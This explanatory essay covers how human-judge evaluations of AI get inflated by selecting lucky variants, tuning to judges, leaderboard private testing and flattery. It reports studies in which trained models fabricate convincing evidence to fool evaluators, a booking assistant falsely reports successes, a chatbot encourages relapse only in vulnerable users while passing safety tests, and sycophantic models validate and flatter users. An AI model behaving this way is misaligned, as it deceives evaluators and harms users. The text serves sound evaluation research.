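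50% + 2.04 × 10 points ≈ 70%

Suppose a company collects 25 verdicts on each of thirty AI variants, and the judges are only guessing, so every variant has a 50% chance of winning each verdict. If the company reports only the best variant, a score of 18 out of 25 looks impressive, because its 95% interval of 52% to 86% seems to rule out guessing. A single variant would score 18 or higher only about 2% of the time, but at least one of the thirty will do so about half the time. If the company then tests the winner on fresh judges, whose verdicts played no part in building or selecting it, its expected score is 50%.

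The luck grows with the number of variants and shrinks with the number of judges. These are the winner's expected scores when every variant's true pass rate is 50%:

| Variants tested | 25 judges each | 100 judges each | 400 judges each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 53% | 51% |
| 10 | 65% | 58% | 54% |
| 30 | 70% | 60% | 55% |
| 100 | 75% | 63% | 56% |

In practice, some variants really are better than others. If true pass rates have a standard deviation of 5 points around 50%, the top scorer of thirty variants will score about 73% with 25 judges, but its true rate will average only about 55%. The company was right to pick that variant, but it shouldn't publish the 73%. Testing the variant on a hundred new judges would give a margin of error of about 10 points, which is enough to reveal most of the exaggeration.

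### How the Turing test persona was selected

GPT-4.5's 73% pass rate also followed a search for good prompts. In their 2023 public test, Jones and Bergen tried many prompts for GPT-4, with pass rates from 6% to 49.7%. Their software used the better prompts in more games. The best prompt was used in 855 games, so luck can explain only a little of its score.

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) adapted that prompt to have GPT-4 play a concise young person who used slang, made occasional spelling errors and didn't take the game very seriously. For the three-player test, Jones and Bergen tested five prompts and seven models on visitors to their website in another exploratory study. They kept the best-performing persona prompt, along with GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B.

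They then registered their hypotheses and tested the winners in new games with students and online workers, excluding 23 people who had taken part in a similar experiment. The 73% comes only from these new games, so a lucky score among the website's visitors can't have inflated it.

However, using new judges doesn't remove the advantage a system has with the kind of judge it was tuned to. Several rounds of selection had favoured a persona that suited people who regard slang and spelling mistakes as human, and new judges who share that belief will make the same error. The persona may also suit some groups better than others, since LLaMa's results suggest this: it was more successful with online workers than with undergraduates.

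Whether it matters that an AI was tuned to win over its judges depends on the claim being tested. A tester who wants to know if a fraudster could use an AI to fool ordinary people should use the best persona she can find, because the fraudster would. But that persona may not fool people who have learned how easily a chatbot can fake a typo.

### Private tests and public rankings

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people submit a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that companies use to advertise their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that the Arena had let some developers test several variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the month before it released Llama 4.

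To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. With similar margins, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

Developers usually test variants that differ, which gives them more to choose from. Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. These experiments are better evidence than the paper's simulations, which it reports inconsistently. It gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, but this doesn't make the experiment with identical copies less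 persuasive.

If a published model keeps collecting votes, the new voters act as fresh judges, so the advantage it got from luck should fade, but its fit to Arena voters won't. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a set of Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit for other tasks was limited. A company could therefore climb the ranking without improving its model much for people who use it differently from Arena voters.

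A ranking based on many votes can also be easy to change. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came top. The researchers looked for the votes whose removal would affect the ranking most, so removing the same number at random would rarely matter. But the result means the top models can be almost tied even after a huge number of votes.

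Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Publishing every score seems more important, because readers who know that a model was the best of 27 variants can discount its score accordingly.

### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

Training can produce behaviour that none of a developer's original variants showed, whereas selection only picks among those variants. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots towards answers that people approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined whether this training made answers more correct or only more convincing.

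Thirty-five experienced readers judged a model's answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each. Ten students who knew how to program had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. All of them earned more for correct verdicts. They approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often than the untrained models', although the answers were hardly more correct. These are the shares of wrong answers that they accepted:

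| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests like those people write | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators put in at least as much time as before, using the full three minutes on the questions both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained models' wrong answers were harder to catch. The models invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and argued more consistently for the wrong option. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but some from the trained model passed every test.

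When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct rather than for winning approval, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem was therefore what the training rewarded. The models were small and dated from 2023, and the evaluators had limited time, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current chatbots. The results still show how a developer could see approval rise in every test and wrongly conclude that its model had improved.

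Later experiments found similar side effects. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's answers got the top rating after training on feedback, but the model also made more unverified claims and more often misled people with true statements (paltering). El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales, votes and engagement went up, and so did disinformation and misrepresentation of products. Because the audiences were simulated, the experiment didn't measure how many real customers would have believed the sales pitches.

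Developers can also train a model directly on how far it changes people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* did this in experiments with 76,977 people. Persuasion training made open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale, and the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points. The gain was only 0.63 points for models that big companies had already trained extensively.

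The researchers also estimated how persuasive an AI would be with the best combination of model, instructions and training. They chose 500 conversations using predictions based on other conversations, then measured the effect in the chosen ones, because picking the combination with the highest score would have favored lucky ones. The effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. In the chosen conversations, 29.7% of the AI's claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

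The false claims may not be why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Checking a chatbot's claims is a good way to find out whether it persuades honestly, but removing the false ones might not make it much less persuasive.

### Flattery that users liked

Approval can be misleading, as OpenAI learned in April 2025 when an update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users or flatter them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

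The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that guided training. OpenAI thought this had probably contributed to the model's sycophancy, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Before the release, automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the experts' unease against the favourable results, and it decided to release the update.

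A larger trial would probably not have helped. If people enjoy being agreed with, adding more participants only gives a more precise estimate of how much they enjoy it. The experts were more useful because they were judging something different, whether the model behaved as its designers intended. OpenAI has since promised to give such testing more weight and to let concerns about behaviour block a release.

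Experimental evidence suggests that people like sycophantic answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model more.

But it would be too simple to say that human ratings always teach AI to flatter. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most evidence for that explanation is observational and doesn't separate the possible causes. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large sets of human preferences. For each pair of answers, they checked whether people had preferred the one that agreed more with the user:

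| Source of the preferences | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers for Anthropic | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena voters | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| People in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

In the remaining cases, the two answers agreed with the user equally. Much of the preference for agreement also came from cases where the user was right. The sources differed most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in the five-country project slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The tasks and prompts differed too, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the raters. Still, a developer may get a more flattering chatbot from one group of raters than from another.

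Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning flattery. The rule for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". For each of 20 values, they then trained a small model under rules that favoured the value and, separately, under rules that favoured its opposite. Favouring the value produced more unwarranted agreement in all 20 cases, and the average gap grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 2.95 points after 1,000. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, so we can't infer from the result how common it is. But it does show that a bias too small to notice in a judge's scores can grow as a developer trains a model to raise them.

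Raters may not have settled preferences for an AI to learn from. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between two texts, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

### An AI that knows its judge

An AI can also adapt to a judge during the conversation or use what it remembers about her, much as the film character Ava was designed to appeal to one man. Bringing in new judges doesn't prevent this, because the AI starts adapting to each one as soon as they begin talking.

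Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared 14 models' answers to messages from invented users, with and without a one-paragraph description of the user before the message. The description raised the rate of unwarranted agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference, so the effect depended on whom the description was about, not just on its presence.

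Smaller studies with more realistic material found similar results. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Summaries of what the AI remembered about a user were associated with the largest increases in agreement, including a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that systems which extract and store memories were more sycophantic than models that reread the old conversations. A company that tests its chatbot on first-time users but releases it with memory may therefore underestimate how much it will flatter regular users.

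Knowing the judge seems to help less with changing her political opinions. In the *Levers* experiments, giving the AI personal information about people increased its effect by only 0.43 points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites gains of about 3 points in some studies and little or none in others. An AI needs to know what someone thinks to agree with her, but it also needs a good argument to change her mind, and that argument may work on most people.

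### What a panel can't average away

A panel of judges protects against the quirks of individuals. If one judge believes that anyone who mentions football must be human, a developer who tests only on her may end up with a chatbot that talks about football. On a panel of twenty, winning her over gains the chatbot only one vote.

A panel gives no such protection against a weakness that most judges share. In Wen's experiments, between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the task, made more errors after the training, so the effect wasn't limited to a few gullible people. If all the answers were equally convincing, a majority vote of five independent evaluators would have accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than one person before the training, but considerably more after it. Individuals accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training, and the majority would have accepted about 33%.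 After the training, individuals accepted 65.1% and the majority would have accepted about 77%.

The opposite danger is that a weakness affects so few people that it hardly changes the average. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful desire, such as wanting to use drugs again. Only 2% of these users would reward the chatbot for encouraging the desire. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests did not change after training.

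Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and such a chatbot gives harmful advice to 90% of them and to nobody else. The overall rate is 1.8%, which a company might dismiss as an occasional error. With 30 randomly chosen judges, there is a 55% chance that none is susceptible. The company would need about 150 judges for a 95% chance of including at least one, and her bad experience would be a single complaint among 150 verdicts.

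Attempts to correct the behaviour sometimes hid it. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful advice, but it improved the models' scores on the standard tests. In another setting, a booking assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues had an AI judge remove harmful conversations from the training data, they in effect optimised the assistant against that judge as well, and it stopped lying but began steering users away from booking at all.

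No real people took part in that experiment. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related problems in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Severe risk of distorting a user's view of reality was the most common severe problem they measured. It appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, which could still be more than a thousand conversations in their sample.

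In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of this or similar harm got more thumbs-ups than usual. This suggests that ratings can reward conversations that leave people worse off, though it doesn't show that Claude had learned to pick out vulnerable people. Users also can't report a harm in their ratings if they don't know it has happened. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users had come to believe conspiracy theories or other distortions that Claude had endorsed, and most of those users expressed no regret.

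### Comparing the defences

No single precaution deals with all of these problems:

| Defence | Lucky selection | Weaknesses most judges share | Adapting to one judge | Harm to a few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh judges | Yes | No | No | No |
| Undisclosed panel | Yes, if its scores stay secret | No | Partly | No |
| Varied recruitment | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Checking facts | No | Yes, where there are facts to check | Yes, where there are facts to check | Only in the conversations checked |
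| Reporting the worst-affected group | No | No | No | Yes, if the tester knows where to look |

Fresh judges are the cheapest defence and should be standard whenever a developer has chosen among variants. But each panel is fresh only for its first test. If a company keeps adjusting its chatbot and trying new panels until it passes, it is again picking the luckiest of many results, so it should report how many attempts it made.

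A developer can't tune a system to an undisclosed panel, because it never learns who the members are or what verdict each one gave. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who score it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among them. This protection is weaker when raters hold the conversation themselves, because their messages reveal something about them to the model. A tester could also have the conversation scored by a displaced judge, who reads it without having taken part, since the AI has adapted to somebody else.

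Recruiting varied judges helps when one group has a weakness that another lacks, but it won't reveal a weakness that everyone shares. Arena voters and people in the five-country project had different enough preferences that a tester could learn something by using both groups. She should report each group's verdicts separately.

Wen's results with models rewarded for correctness suggest that checking facts is the strongest defence where it is possible. A tester can run a program on a full set of tests, or compare what a chatbot says about a gearbox with what the chatbot was told. In a persuasion test, she can check the claims but not whether the persuadee's new opinion is right. She also has to look for paltering, since a seller who truthfully praises a car's new tyres may be distracting the buyer from the gearbox.

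Reporting results for the worst-affected group alongside the average can reveal harm that would be missed in the average alone, but this requires enough people in each group. A company worried about lonely or easily led users should recruit them deliberately, with suitable safeguards, rather than rely on a random sample to include them.

This defence has its own selection effect. If a tester divides 500 judges into ten equal groups that are all fooled 50% of the time, the worst-affected group will appear to be fooled about 61% of the time by chance. The tester can avoid a false alarm by naming the groups of concern before the test, or by retesting the apparent worst group with new judges from that group.
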